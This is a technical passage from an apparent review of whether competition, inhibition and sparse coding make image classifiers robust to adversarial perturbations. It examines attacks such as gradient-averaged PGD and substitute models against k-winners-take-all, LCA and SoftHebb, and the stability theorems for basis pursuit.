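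To average the gradient over many of these plateaus, they drew the 20,000 shifts for each step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the whole budget. They used the shifts in opposite pairs, adding a shift to the image and subtracting the same shift from it.

The five-unit example shows how this helps. Suppose the attacker adds random shifts of about 0.2 to the drives. Units 2 and 3 then each win a place about half the time, and the average gradient is

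(1, 1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) instead of (1, 3, 0, 0, 0)

The average shows that raising unit 3 would lower the total, which the gradient at the original point does not show. The average still leaves out the jumps, because no gradient on a plateau includes them, but it gives the attacker a useful direction.

With 100 steps, the attack computes two million gradients per image. It reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and from about 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same networks and did not increase the perturbation budget, so these adversarial examples already existed and the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

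The second result means that the layer made adversarial training ineffective. The network with rectifiers had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, although nobody attacked it with averaged gradients. Like thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all had weakened the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps could also create new adversarial examples near images that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently. The change of class in the five-unit example is one such case.

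### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker can also avoid the jagged gradients by attacking a substitute model instead. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defenses this way in *Beware the Black-Box*, including k-winners-take-all. In the weaker version, the attacker trains the substitute on the defense's original training data. In the adaptive version, the attacker has the defended network label the training images and some synthetic images, then trains the substitute to copy those labels. The substitute was a small convolutional network with ordinary rectifiers, so its gradients were usable.

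The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the momentum iterative method, an attack similar to PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. Both the undefended network and the one with k-winners-take-all were ResNet56s.

| What the attacker has | Undefended | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| All the training data, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Half the training images, plus queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
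| All the training images, plus queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The layer made no difference against attacks that didn't use queries, and the defended network did considerably worse than the undefended one against the attack that did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, the strongest version of the query-based attack reduced accuracy to 11.1% without the defense and 6.3% with it.

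Mahmood and colleagues attribute the deficit on CIFAR-10 to lower clean accuracy. Their k-winners-take-all network classified 87.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network, partly because they built the two in different software frameworks. This gap of about 5 points seems too small to explain a loss of 12 to 24 points under attack. Even if the software difference caused the whole deficit, the layer would not have protected the network.

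Xiao and colleagues' own transfer test gave the layer a much better result. With a VGG19 as the source model, accuracy under attack was 62.6% with k-winners-take-all and 18.9% with rectifiers. The difference between the two studies shows how much a transfer attack depends on the source model. Mahmood and colleagues argue that a new activation function should not be expected to make a network more secure if the network treats clean images almost exactly as before. Many of the perturbations computed on their substitute models, which had no winner-take-all layers, also worked on the defended network, so the two kinds of network must share many weaknesses.

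### Local competition with random winners

In a local winner-take-all layer, units compete in small blocks, and one unit per block responds. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, let chance decide the winner, on the grounds that real neurons also respond differently to repeated presentations of the same stimulus. In a block with drives h₁ to h_U, unit u wins with probability

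P(u wins) = e^{h_u} / Σ_v e^{h_v}

The winning unit outputs its drive and the others output zero. If two units have drives of 2 and 1, the layer outputs (2, 0) 73% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise.

The design has a second source of randomness. During training, the network learns a probability of keeping each connection, or each block of filters in a convolutional layer. Whenever it classifies an image, it uses these probabilities to randomly select which ones to keep, and it averages its outputs over five selections to make the result more stable.

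Panousis and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, using 500 steps, and at 0.031 on CIFAR-10, using 200. Their ablation on MNIST separates competition from randomness. These are the figures for a network with an ordinary softmax output and two units per block:

| Hidden layers | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifiers | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| Fixed winners (the largest drive wins) | 99.3% | 30.2% |
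| Fixed winners, random connections | 99.4% | 89.0% |
| Random winners | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Random winners, random connections | 99.2% | 93.5% |

Competition alone added 22 points. Adding either kind of randomness raised accuracy by about 60 more points, and using both added little beyond that. The benefit of fixed winners was also inconsistent across three other networks with different output layers, where they changed accuracy under PGD by +29.5, +4.1 and −7.9 points. Even these figures may overstate the layer's robustness, because its output jumps when the winner changes, as in k-winners-take-all.

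Choosing the winners at random makes the gradient noisy unless the attacker averages it over many draws. Suppose the derivative for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 over the draws and a standard deviation of 1. The sign from a single draw is right 54% of the time. Averaging 400 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and the sign is then right about 98% of the time. Taking 500 PGD steps also averages out some of the noise, because wrong moves partly cancel, but it is much less efficient.

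The paper's main text does not mention averaging the attack's gradients. Panousis and colleagues used the same attack settings as Verma and Swami's study of error-correcting output codes so that the results would be comparable. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that defense in 2020, which showed that the settings were too weak to test it.

Other details point to masking. On CIFAR-10, the full design reached 86.9% accuracy on clean images and 81.4% under PGD, without adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD was about ten points above that of the best RobustBench model that Boytsov and colleagues cited in 2024, at nearly the same attack budget. Panousis and colleagues plotted the network's outputs during an attack and found that they changed little and inconsistently. They concluded that the attacker is "completely obstructed" from using gradient information, probably because of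 the two kinds of random sampling. This describes gradient masking, although they present it as a strength.

DeepFool estimates of the distance to the decision boundary were larger in the random networks than in the ordinary MNIST network, especially along patterns of low and medium spatial frequency, where the ordinary network was most fragile. But noisy gradients can make DeepFool overestimate this distance, so it's unclear from these estimates whether the boundary moved.

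A better test would run PGD with gradients averaged over several hundred draws, and check that doubling the number of draws does not reduce accuracy further. Until someone does this, the ablation supports only the conclusion that most of the measured gain came from randomness that the attack handled poorly. The same doubt applies to the versions that Panousis and colleagues combined with adversarial training.

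### SoftHebb

Competition can also shape what a network learns. In competitive learning, units compete to respond to each training image, and the winners adjust their weights to match it more closely. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, built a layer of this kind with a soft competition, in which the losers still respond a little. It scales the image x to length 1 and computes each unit's weighted sum u_k = w_k · x. The output is then

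y_k = b^{u_k + c_k} / Σ_l b^{u_l + c_l}

where c_k is a learned bias and the base b sets how fierce the competition is. This is divisive normalization applied to exponentials. With a very large b, it approaches a layer in which a single unit takes everything. At moderate values, it is smooth and has no jumps.

The weights follow a Hebbian rule with learning rate η:

Δw_ik = η · y_k · (x_i − u_k w_ik)

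When a unit responds strongly to an image, the rule moves its weights towards that image, while the second term keeps the length of the weight vector close to 1. Over many images, each unit's weights approach the average of a group of similar images, such as 4s in one style of handwriting. The rule uses no labels. Moraitis and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier on top of the finished layer to identify the digits.

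With 2,000 units, SoftHebb reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, and a network of the same size trained by backpropagation, the standard method of training all layers together from the labels, reached 98.65%. PGD reduced the backpropagation network to about 50% accuracy at ε = 16/255. SoftHebb fell to a similar level only at 64/255, where the backpropagation network's accuracy was already zero. SoftHebb was also more robust on Fashion-MNIST, though less accurate on clean images (87.5% against 90.6%).

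To make SoftHebb misread a 4, the attack had to change the image until it looked like a 0 to a person as well, whereas the backpropagation network misread perturbed images that still clearly showed a 4.

To test whether the softmax alone made SoftHebb robust, Moraitis and colleagues trained a network by backpropagation with a softmax in its hidden layer. That network was less robust than SoftHebb and less accurate on clean MNIST images (94.4%). They also compared 100 SoftHebb units with 100 features from K-means, which groups similar images around their averages, and from principal components analysis. SoftHebb was the most robust, and they concluded that its learned features explain the difference. However, this second comparison changed more than the features, because K-means and principal components classified poorly with a softmax and the researchers gave them rectifiers instead. Neither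 the softmax alone nor unsupervised features alone matched SoftHebb's robustness, but these results don't rule out that the combination matters.

These controls don't test for gradient masking. A softmax with a high base can saturate, which leaves PGD with near-zero gradients. But PGD could hardly have turned a 4 into a recognizable 0 with useless gradients, so the gradients must have been informative, at least at large perturbation budgets. A gradient-free attack such as Square would test whether closer adversarial examples exist.

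The bigger limitation is that a single SoftHebb layer scales poorly to more complex images, reaching only 50.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Pixel averages work well as templates for centered digits but poorly for animals and vehicles, which appear in many poses and against many backgrounds.

### A learning rule based on several features of the cortex

Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, published in March, took a related approach. Their rule produces sparse weights without an explicit penalty, and in its main version every weight stays at or above zero, so that all connections are excitatory. In the hidden layers, the weight from input i to unit j changes by

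Δw_ij = η · z_j · (x_i − Σ_k z_k w_ik)

where z_j is the activity of unit j. The sum over k is the layer's joint reconstruction of input i, so each unit learns from what the whole layer has failed to explain. Units compete to account for the image, as in sparse coding, but here the competition takes place during learning. When the network classifies an image, a hidden unit simply computes a weighted sum, and no winner silences it.

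The output layer learns through a similar Hebbian rule combined with weight perturbation. In weight perturbation, the training program makes small random changes to the weights, measures whether the loss rises or falls, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This avoids sending error signals backward through the network, a process neuroscientists consider implausible in a brain.

Inoue and colleagues used fully connected networks with 2,000 hidden units and 10 outputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and deeper ones with up to ten hidden layers on MNIST. The smaller networks were slightly less accurate on clean images than the comparison methods. Inoue and colleagues report better resistance to adversarial attacks than with either backpropagation or an earlier Hebbian method by Krotov and Hopfield.

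In the version with nonnegative weights, each hidden layer subtracts the mean of its activity, divides by the standard deviation, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. An attack has to differentiate through all these steps, including the mean and standard deviation, or it will follow the wrong gradient, as in ConwayNet. The version without the weight constraint is a useful comparison because it uses plain rectifiers without this normalization. If both versions resist a strong attack equally well, the normalization is probably not what hinders the attacker.

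### Class selectivity

A network can be sparse in another sense, when each unit responds to few classes rather than few units responding to each image. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied this property directly. They measured a unit's selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

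where μ_max is its mean response to the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its mean response to all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that responds equally to all classes has 0. By adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity, they could raise or lower it without changing the architecture. No unit silences another in these networks, so the experiment tests sparse responses apart from the jumps of a winner-take-all layer.

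Networks with higher selectivity were more vulnerable to common corruptions such as noise and blur, but more robust to white-box attacks. They also had smaller Jacobians, which help only if the margin does not shrink as well. Leavitt and Morcos found that gradient masking did not fully explain the higher accuracy under attack, so selective responses may provide a real but partial benefit.

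## Why might competition in a sparse code resist small perturbations?

In a sparse code, two units compete only to the extent that their atoms overlap, whereas a winner-take-all layer ranks units by their drives alone. A weakly driven unit in a sparse code can therefore stay active if no other active unit accounts for its part of the image. A unit's output also rises smoothly from zero as it crosses the threshold, so the code doesn't have the jumps that hampered gradient attacks on k-winners-take-all.

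### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell and colleagues introduced the LCA in 2008 as a network that computes a sparse code through inhibition between its units. Each unit k has an atom φ_k of length 1, an internal state u_k (comparable to a neuron's membrane potential) and an output a_k. Paiton and colleagues use a version in which outputs can't be negative:

b_k = φ_k · x

τ du_k/dt = b_k − u_k − Σ_{n≠k} (φ_k · φ_n) a_n

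a_k = max(0, u_k − λ)

The drive b_k measures how well the image x matches the unit's atom. The leak term −u_k pulls the state back towards zero, so a unit without competitors settles at u_k = b_k. The sum is the lateral inhibition, weighted by the overlap between atoms. The constant τ sets the speed, and λ is both the threshold and the penalty on activity in the sparse coding objective.

Take the earlier example of two atoms with an inner product of 0.8, λ = 0.1 and an image that is an exact copy of atom 1. The drives are 1 and 0.8. If both states start at zero and we advance the equations in steps of half of τ, the network develops like this:

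| Step | u₁ | u₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both units respond at first because both atoms resemble the image. Unit 1 has the larger drive, so it inhibits unit 2 more than unit 2 inhibits it, and the gap widens until unit 2 falls below the threshold at step 21. This is called explaining away, because once unit 1 accounts for the image, too little of it remains unexplained to keep unit 2 active. In a rectified layer with the same threshold but no inhibition, both units would keep responding, at 0.9 and 0.7.

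### Curved iso-response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues base their argument for robustness on iso-response surfaces, the sets of inputs that produce the same response in a given unit. For a pointwise unit, this surface is flat because changes perpendicular to the unit's weights don't affect its response. In an LCA layer, such a change can activate a competing unit.

To see the effect, describe an image by two numbers, p along atom 1 and q perpendicular to it, on the side where atom 2 lies. Atom 1 is then (1, 0) and atom 2 is (0.8, 0.6). Solving the equations for the settled state gives, as long as unit 1 is active,

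a₁ = p − 0.1 if q is below 0.033

a₁ = p − 1.33q − 0.056 if q is above 0.033

At q = 0, unit 2 is silent, and unit 1 responds with 0.5 when p is 0.6. At q = 0.3, unit 2 is active, and p has to be about 0.96 for unit 1 to give the same response. The line of equal response therefore bends away from the origin as the image moves towards atom 2. When a unit has competitors on all sides, the bending happens in many directions, and Paiton and colleagues compare the resulting shape to an irregular cone around the unit's own atom.

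A unit's response doesn't change along an iso-response surface, so its gradient is perpendicular to the surface. An attacker who wants to raise a pointwise unit's response therefore moves parallel to its weights, wherever the image is. In the LCA example, the gradient of a₁ at the image (1, 0.3) is (1, −1.33). Following this gradient takes the image towards the line through atom 1 and then along it, so the image comes to look more like atom 1. If the atoms are recognizable parts of digits or objects, the attacker has to add something a person could recognize.

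Paiton and colleagues measured this curvature in LCA networks trained on 16 × 16 patches of natural scenes. For each of 100 units per network, they took 600 planes containing the unit's atom, half tilted towards another unit's atom and half in random directions. They presented 900 images from each plane and fitted a parabola to the line where the response was half its maximum. The line bent away from the origin in nearly all the planes relevant to the data. The bend increased with the number of atoms per pixel, much more from 4 to 10 than from 2 to 4.

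A multilayer network of pointwise units can also have curved surfaces, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they bend outward. In the doctoral thesis *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, Paiton (2019) measured a deep rectified autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) and found curvature in both directions.

The curvature changes the direction of an attack but does not make the unit less sensitive. Adding a small amount ε of atom 1 to the image raises a₁ by exactly ε, provided the same units stay active. The gradient's component along atom 1 is therefore 1, and any perpendicular component makes the gradient longer. At (1, 0.3) its length is 1.67, compared with 1 for a rectified unit with the same atom. From that point, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.33 to silence unit 1, but 0.9 to silence the rectified unit. As with divisive normalization,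 the attacker can suppress a unit by strengthening the units that compete with it.

Paiton's thesis argues that switching units off isn't enough to make a network predict another class, so at least part of the perturbation must raise the responses that support that class. This argument is strongest for targeted attacks that require high confidence, because an attacker who accepts any error may only need to weaken the units that support the correct class.

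### Attacks on MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues then attacked eight pairs of fully connected networks. One network in each pair had an LCA first layer, which learned its atoms without labels, followed by a classifier trained on its codes. The other used leaky rectifiers, learned all its weights from labels, and had the same number of trainable weights. On MNIST, all the networks classified 98.0% to 98.8% of clean images correctly. On cropped, grayscale CIFAR-10 images, the LCA networks reached 56% to 69%, one to five points below the networks they were paired with.

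For each test image, Paiton and colleagues picked a wrong label at random and perturbed the image towards it in up to 500 steps of 0.005 per pixel, following the sign of the gradient. They set no perturbation budget, but pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. The attack stopped once the network's confidence in the target label reached 90%. They recorded the mean squared difference between the original and perturbed images, so their results are perturbation sizes rather than robust accuracies.

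In all but one pair, fooling the LCA network took a larger perturbation on average. On MNIST, the perturbed images also looked more like the target digit, as expected from the geometric argument. In one example, a 1 resembled a 3 by the time the network classified it as a 3. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were too hard to interpret. The geometric argument is only approximate here, because a step along the gradient's sign is generally not perpendicular to the iso-response surface.

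The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and when the classifier had an extra layer. Paiton and colleagues had expected this, since the curvature constrains an attack only as far as the classifier depends on particular LCA units. They also agree with Schott and colleagues, who had argued that putting a standard classifier on top of a robust code makes the system vulnerable again. (Schott and colleagues' own defense, from 2018, fits a separate generative model of each digit to the image.)

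Larger dictionaries had more strongly curved surfaces, which in theory should have made the networks harder to attack, but the experiments showed no such improvement. Paiton and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries were too small, because the largest had about 4 atoms per pixel and the curvature increased mainly beyond that.

The LCA layers also differ from the rectified ones in both inhibition and how they learned their features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of inhibition. A fairer control would use the LCA's atoms in a rectified layer without inhibition. Paiton's thesis tests such a network on clean MNIST images. It reached only 82.8% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a classifier trained on LCA codes, so it would have been a poor match for an attack experiment.

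### Confidence as a stopping rule

If an attack stops at 90% confidence, the size of the perturbation it needs depends on the scale of the network's outputs, even though rescaling them doesn't change the network's decisions. Suppose there are two classes, and the target's output minus the correct class's output is −2 + d after a perturbation of length d. The decision changes at d = 2, and confidence reaches 90% at d = 4.2, where the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If both outputs are halved, the difference becomes −1 + 0.5d. The decision still changes at d = 2, but confidence doesn't reach 90% until d = 6.4. The mean squared difference between the original and perturbed inputs more than doubles, although the network is just as easy to fool.

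Paiton and colleagues knew of this problem and adjusted for it through calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels. They divided each network's outputs by a constant T before computing the confidence. To measure calibration, they sorted the test images into 50 bins B_m by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |confidence(B_m) − accuracy(B_m)|

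where n is the number of images and ECE stands for expected calibration error. They then chose T so that the two networks in each pair had nearly the same error. For the smallest pair on MNIST, T was 0.65 for the LCA network and 1 for its partner. A T below 1 raises confidence, so this choice made the LCA network easier to attack by their measure. For another pair, the values were 0.68 and 0.5, which favored the LCA network.

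This removes the crudest distortion, but two networks can have the same calibration error when one is overconfident and the other underconfident. Calibration error is also measured on clean test images, and confidence may behave differently along the path of an attack. Recording the perturbation at which the label first changes would avoid the problem altogether. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how the curvature affects the decision boundary.

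### Gradients through the recurrent steps

The code results from many rounds of inhibition, and an exact gradient has to pass back through all of them. If the attacker differentiates only the drive and treats the inhibition as constant, the gradient of a₁ in the example is (1, 0) instead of (1, −1.33), which leaves out the effect of the competition. Applying the chain rule to every step the network performs gives the exact gradient of that computation, although gradients can shrink or explode over many steps.

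Paiton and colleagues don't state explicitly that they unrolled the recurrence in this way. They inspected the gradient values by hand for all models and attacks to check for masking. The attacks also always reached 90% confidence, usually well before the 500th step, and the results held for many different step sizes, so the gradients clearly contained useful information. But somewhat inaccurate gradients could also have produced these results. An attack with no limit on perturbation size still reaches 90% confidence if it takes an indirect path, but it may end farther from the original image, which counts as robustness in this test.

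The Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalizes the size of the perturbation directly, partly addresses this concern. On the smallest MNIST pair, it again required a larger perturbation to reach 90% confidence for the LCA network than for its counterpart. Both attacks use the network's own gradients, though, so a gradient-free or transfer attack would be a more independent check.

Paiton's thesis also compares the LCA with LISTA, a feedforward network whose layers are trained to approximate the steps of sparse coding. LISTA networks with 5, 20 and 50 layers produced codes close to the LCA's, but smaller perturbations fooled the classifiers trained on them, and adding layers didn't help. The thesis presents this as evidence for the recurrent competition. It could also mean that the LCA's gradients were harder for an attack to use. Computing perturbations on a LISTA network and applying them to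 the LCA network would help distinguish these explanations, much as BPDA does for other defenses.

The thesis also reports that, on MNIST, fooling the LCA network took larger perturbations than fooling an ordinary network of equal size, whether the attack aimed at the most likely wrong class, the least likely one or any wrong class. The last result suggests that the benefit isn't limited to targeted attacks. In another experiment, the attacker tried to make an autoencoder reconstruct a different digit from the one in the image. This worked on a deep rectified autoencoder and failed on the LCA, but it also failed on single-layer autoencoders without lateral inhibition, so competition can't be the only reason the attack failed.

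### Nearly parallel atoms

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, looked at the code itself and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained a dictionary of 784 atoms on MNIST and measured ‖Δa‖/‖Δx‖, the size of the change in the code relative to the change in the image, for very small perturbations. These were random noise, swaps (small steps from the image towards a different, randomly chosen one) and distortions (elastic warps that displaced points by about a quarter of a pixel).

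Raw pixels have a ratio of 1 for every kind of perturbation. The sparse codes were most sensitive to distortions, less to swaps and least to noise, and distortions outranked swaps at every λ from 0.03 to 3. A classifier needs to be more sensitive to swaps than to distortions, because a swap usually changes the digit while a slight distortion does not. The hidden layer of an ordinary network trained on labels did show this order.

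The cause is overlap between active atoms. Suppose two atoms show the same pen stroke in very slightly different positions, with an inner product of 0.98. If the stroke in the image lies halfway between them, the code is about (0.5, 0.5), ignoring the small reduction due to λ. Move the stroke a little towards the first position, so that the code becomes (0.6, 0.4). The image has changed by 0.1(φ₁ − φ₂), which has a length of only 0.02 because the two atoms nearly cancel. The code has changed by (0.1, −0.1), which has a length of 0.14. For two active atoms with inner product c, the ratio in this direction is

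‖Δa‖/‖Δx‖ = 1/√(1 − c)

or about 7 when c is 0.98. It grows without limit as the atoms become identical.

Larger groups of atoms can cancel even when no two of them are nearly parallel. While the set of active atoms stays the same, the code changes linearly with the image:

Δa = (Φ_Aᵀ Φ_A)⁻¹ Φ_Aᵀ Δx

Here Φ_A contains only the active atoms. For the first digit in the dataset, 122 atoms were active, and the largest overlap between any two was about 0.6, which by itself would give a ratio of about 1.6. But the most sensitive direction had a ratio of 6.33, which two atoms could produce only with an overlap of 0.975. Luther and Seung point out that this violates the restricted isometry property, a condition under which any small set of atoms roughly preserves lengths. Some of their colleagues had believed that it guaranteed stable sparse codes. Engineers can design a dictionary to have this property,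 but a dictionary learned from images need not have it. (*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) gives formal conditions under which a code does stay stable.)

Random noise has little effect because it spreads evenly over all 784 directions of image space, and this digit's code is insensitive to 662 of them. Distortions fall mostly in sensitive directions, partly because the difference between two overlapping strokes looks like a small displacement. But the most sensitive direction looked like fine-grained noise, and an attacker could choose that pattern.

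### The code and the classifier's output

Paiton and colleagues measured how much an image had to change before a classifier confidently reported another class, while Luther and Seung measured how much the code changed. A large change in the code matters only if the classifier's weights carry it through to the output.

In the example of the two strokes, let the margin be w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. If both strokes are equally good evidence for a 7, a sensible classifier gives them equal weights. When both weights are 1, the change of (0.1, −0.1) in the code doesn't affect the margin. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, the same change moves the margin by 0.2, which is ten times the length of the perturbation that caused it. The classifier's stability therefore depends on its weights as well as on the code.

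In Luther and Seung's experiments, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares whole codes and can't learn to disregard particular changes, was less accurate on sparse codes than on raw pixels however many labeled examples it had. A linear classifier was also slightly less accurate on sparse codes when labels were scarce. With many labels it was more accurate on sparse codes, probably because it had enough examples to learn which changes to disregard. Even then, the codes were no better than the outputs of a wide network with random weights. All of these accuracies were measured on clean images, so they show only that a classifier can learn to cope with ordinary variation in handwriting. Luther and Seung add that perturbations made for ordinary networks tend to resemble noise, which sparse codes largely ignore. That could help against transferred perturbations, but a white-box attacker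 can target the directions to which the code is sensitive.

The outward curvature and the high sensitivity both come from overlapping atoms. At an overlap of 0.8, the gradient of a₁ where both units are active has length 1.67 and lies 53° from atom 1. At 0.98, the length is 5 and the angle is 78°. The attack still moves towards atom 1, as Paiton and colleagues predict, but nearly all of the perturbation shifts a stroke by a fraction of a pixel, which few people would notice. An attack therefore has to add a recognizable feature only if the classifier treats such neighboring atoms alike. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Teti and colleagues (2022) later found in *LCANets* that convolutional networks with sparse coding layers were "not very robust to white-box attacks".

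## What do the stability theorems for sparse coding guarantee?

Overlapping atoms can make a sparse code very sensitive, but theorems from signal processing guarantee a stable code when the atoms overlap little and few of them are active. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, including those no attack has found, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. The proof relies on properties of the dictionary, the image and the classifier's weights, not on an attack, so the guarantee can't be an artifact of masked gradients. Its main weakness is that real images and learned dictionaries may not meet the conditions.

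### Conditions for a stable code

In signal processing, sparse coding with the ℓ1 penalty goes by the name of basis pursuit. Suppose that the clean image is exactly Φa, where the atoms have length 1 and the code a has s nonzero coefficients, and that an attacker adds a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. Let μ be the mutual coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, proved a general theorem whose simplest case is as follows. For some number c between 0 and 1, let

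s ≤ (c/2)(1 + 1/μ) and λ = ε/(1 − c)

Then the code of the perturbed image has no active atoms outside the active set of a, and each of its coefficients differs from the one in a by less than

2ε / ((1 + μ)(1 − c))

With c = 2/3, the image may use up to (1 + 1/μ)/3 atoms, the penalty is 3ε, and no coefficient changes by more than 6ε. As c approaches 1, the number of atoms allowed approaches the classical limit of (1 + 1/μ)/2, but the penalty and the bound on the change grow to infinity.

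To see why, let the network use only the atoms in the clean code's active set. At the optimum, none of these atoms has an inner product larger than λ with the residual, the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. An atom outside the set becomes active only if its own inner product with the residual exceeds λ. The perturbation contributes at most ε to this inner product. The rest comes from what the penalty has left unexplained, and reaches the outside atom only through its overlaps with the active ones. The outside atom therefore stays silent if

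ε + λ · sμ / (1 − (s − 1)μ) < λ

The fraction is below 1 exactly when s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, and a large enough λ then satisfies the inequality. A similar calculation shows that no coefficient moves by more than (λ + ε)/(1 − (s − 1)μ). Part of this movement is due to the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients even on a clean image.

The penalty λ has to exceed the perturbation, so a defender must either set it for the largest perturbation expected or raise it at test time, as one sparse coding network does. A high penalty also suppresses the weaker features of clean images.

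### Ten active atoms in 256 dimensions

The coherence of a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't be arbitrarily low. For M atoms in N dimensions, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √( (M − N) / (N(M − 1)) )

With 768 atoms in 256 dimensions, the size of a 16 × 16 patch, μ is at least √(512/(256 · 767)), or about 0.051. The classical limit is then (1 + 19.6)/2, or 10.3, so at most 10 atoms can be active. Even for this best conceivable dictionary, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the code approaches the limit:

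| Active atoms | Penalty λ | Bound on the change in each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1ε | 2.1ε |
| 3 | 1.4ε | 2.7ε |
| 6 | 2.4ε | 4.6ε |
| 8 | 4.5ε | 8.5ε |
| 10 | 35ε | 67ε |

The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker add a perturbation of length 16 × 8/255, or about 0.5, to such a patch. With six active atoms, the theorem guarantees only that coefficients above 2.3 stay active. A patch whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of 3.2 once its mean is removed. If six nearly orthogonal atoms contribute equally to the patch, each coefficient is about 1.3, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them stays active.

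Learned dictionaries are much further from meeting the conditions. In Luther and Seung's MNIST dictionary, one digit activated 122 atoms, two of which overlapped by about 0.6. At a coherence of 0.6, the limit is (1 + 1/0.6)/2 = 1.33, so only one atom can be active. Convolutional dictionaries have a similar problem because they contain every filter at many positions, and shifted copies of a filter can overlap heavily. For example, the small blur filter (1, 2, 1)/√6 has an inner product of 0.67 with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. The convolutional theorems partly compensate for this by counting active atoms only within a neighborhood, so a large image may use many in total.

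Natural images are also only approximately sparse. The theorem treats whatever the s atoms can't represent as part of the perturbation. Suppose ten atoms capture 95% of a patch's energy (its squared length). The remainder has √0.05, or 22%, of the patch's length, which is already larger than many adversarial perturbations. A penalty of three times this remainder would be two thirds of the patch's length, and would set nearly every coefficient to zero.

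### From stable codes to stable labels

*Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) derives a guarantee for classifiers from the stability of the sparse code. If a linear classifier with weights w takes the code as input, changing the code by Δa shifts the output by at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δa‖. The label can't change as long as the margin on the clean code is larger than this bound.

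Their simplest theorem assumes a solver that finds a code with at most k active atoms and a reconstruction error of at most ε. The clean code also meets this description, so the two codes' reconstructions lie within 2ε of each other. The difference between the codes has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the dictionary shrinks the squared length of any such vector by at most a fraction δ, the codes themselves differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), and the label is safe when

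margin > 2‖w‖ε / √(1 − δ)

The guarantee doesn't require the solver to find the right atoms. But finding the code with the fewest active atoms is intractable in general, so networks use basis pursuit instead.

For basis pursuit, Romano and colleagues set λ = 4ε and allow (1 + 1/μ)/3 active atoms, which gives a bound of 7.5ε on the change in each coefficient. Their one-layer corollary wrongly applies this bound to the Euclidean length of the whole change. With four orthogonal atoms active, the penalty alone shrinks each coefficient by 4ε, so the whole change has length 8ε, more than the bound allows. Their condition for a safe label is still sufficient, because it requires a margin of 7.5s‖w‖ε, and 7.5√s‖w‖ε would be enough.

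The same paper gives a bound for a rectified layer without inhibition. This layer can have at most

s ≤ ½ (1 + (a_min/a_max)/μ) − ε/(μ a_max)

active atoms, where a_min and a_max are the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients. For μ = 0.051, coefficients between 1 and 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 4. It falls further as the contrast between coefficients grows, because a strong atom then drives overlapping units as much as a weak atom drives its own. Basis pursuit avoids this because the strong atom explains away its share of the image. This is the clearest theoretical advantage of competition in a sparse code.

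Romano and colleagues compared the rectified layer with basis pursuit under FGSM, using synthetic codes with four active atoms. The two performed similarly with 40 atoms in 100 dimensions. With 150 atoms, the coherence was too high for the rectified layer's bound to guarantee anything, and basis pursuit was visibly more robust.

### Several layers

The guarantee deteriorates quickly with depth. In layered basis pursuit, each layer computes a sparse code of the previous layer's code and inherits its errors. After i layers, the bound on the error is

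ε · 7.5^i · √(k₁k₂…k_i)

where k_j is the largest number of active units in any patch of layer j. With three layers and four active units per patch, this is 3,375ε.

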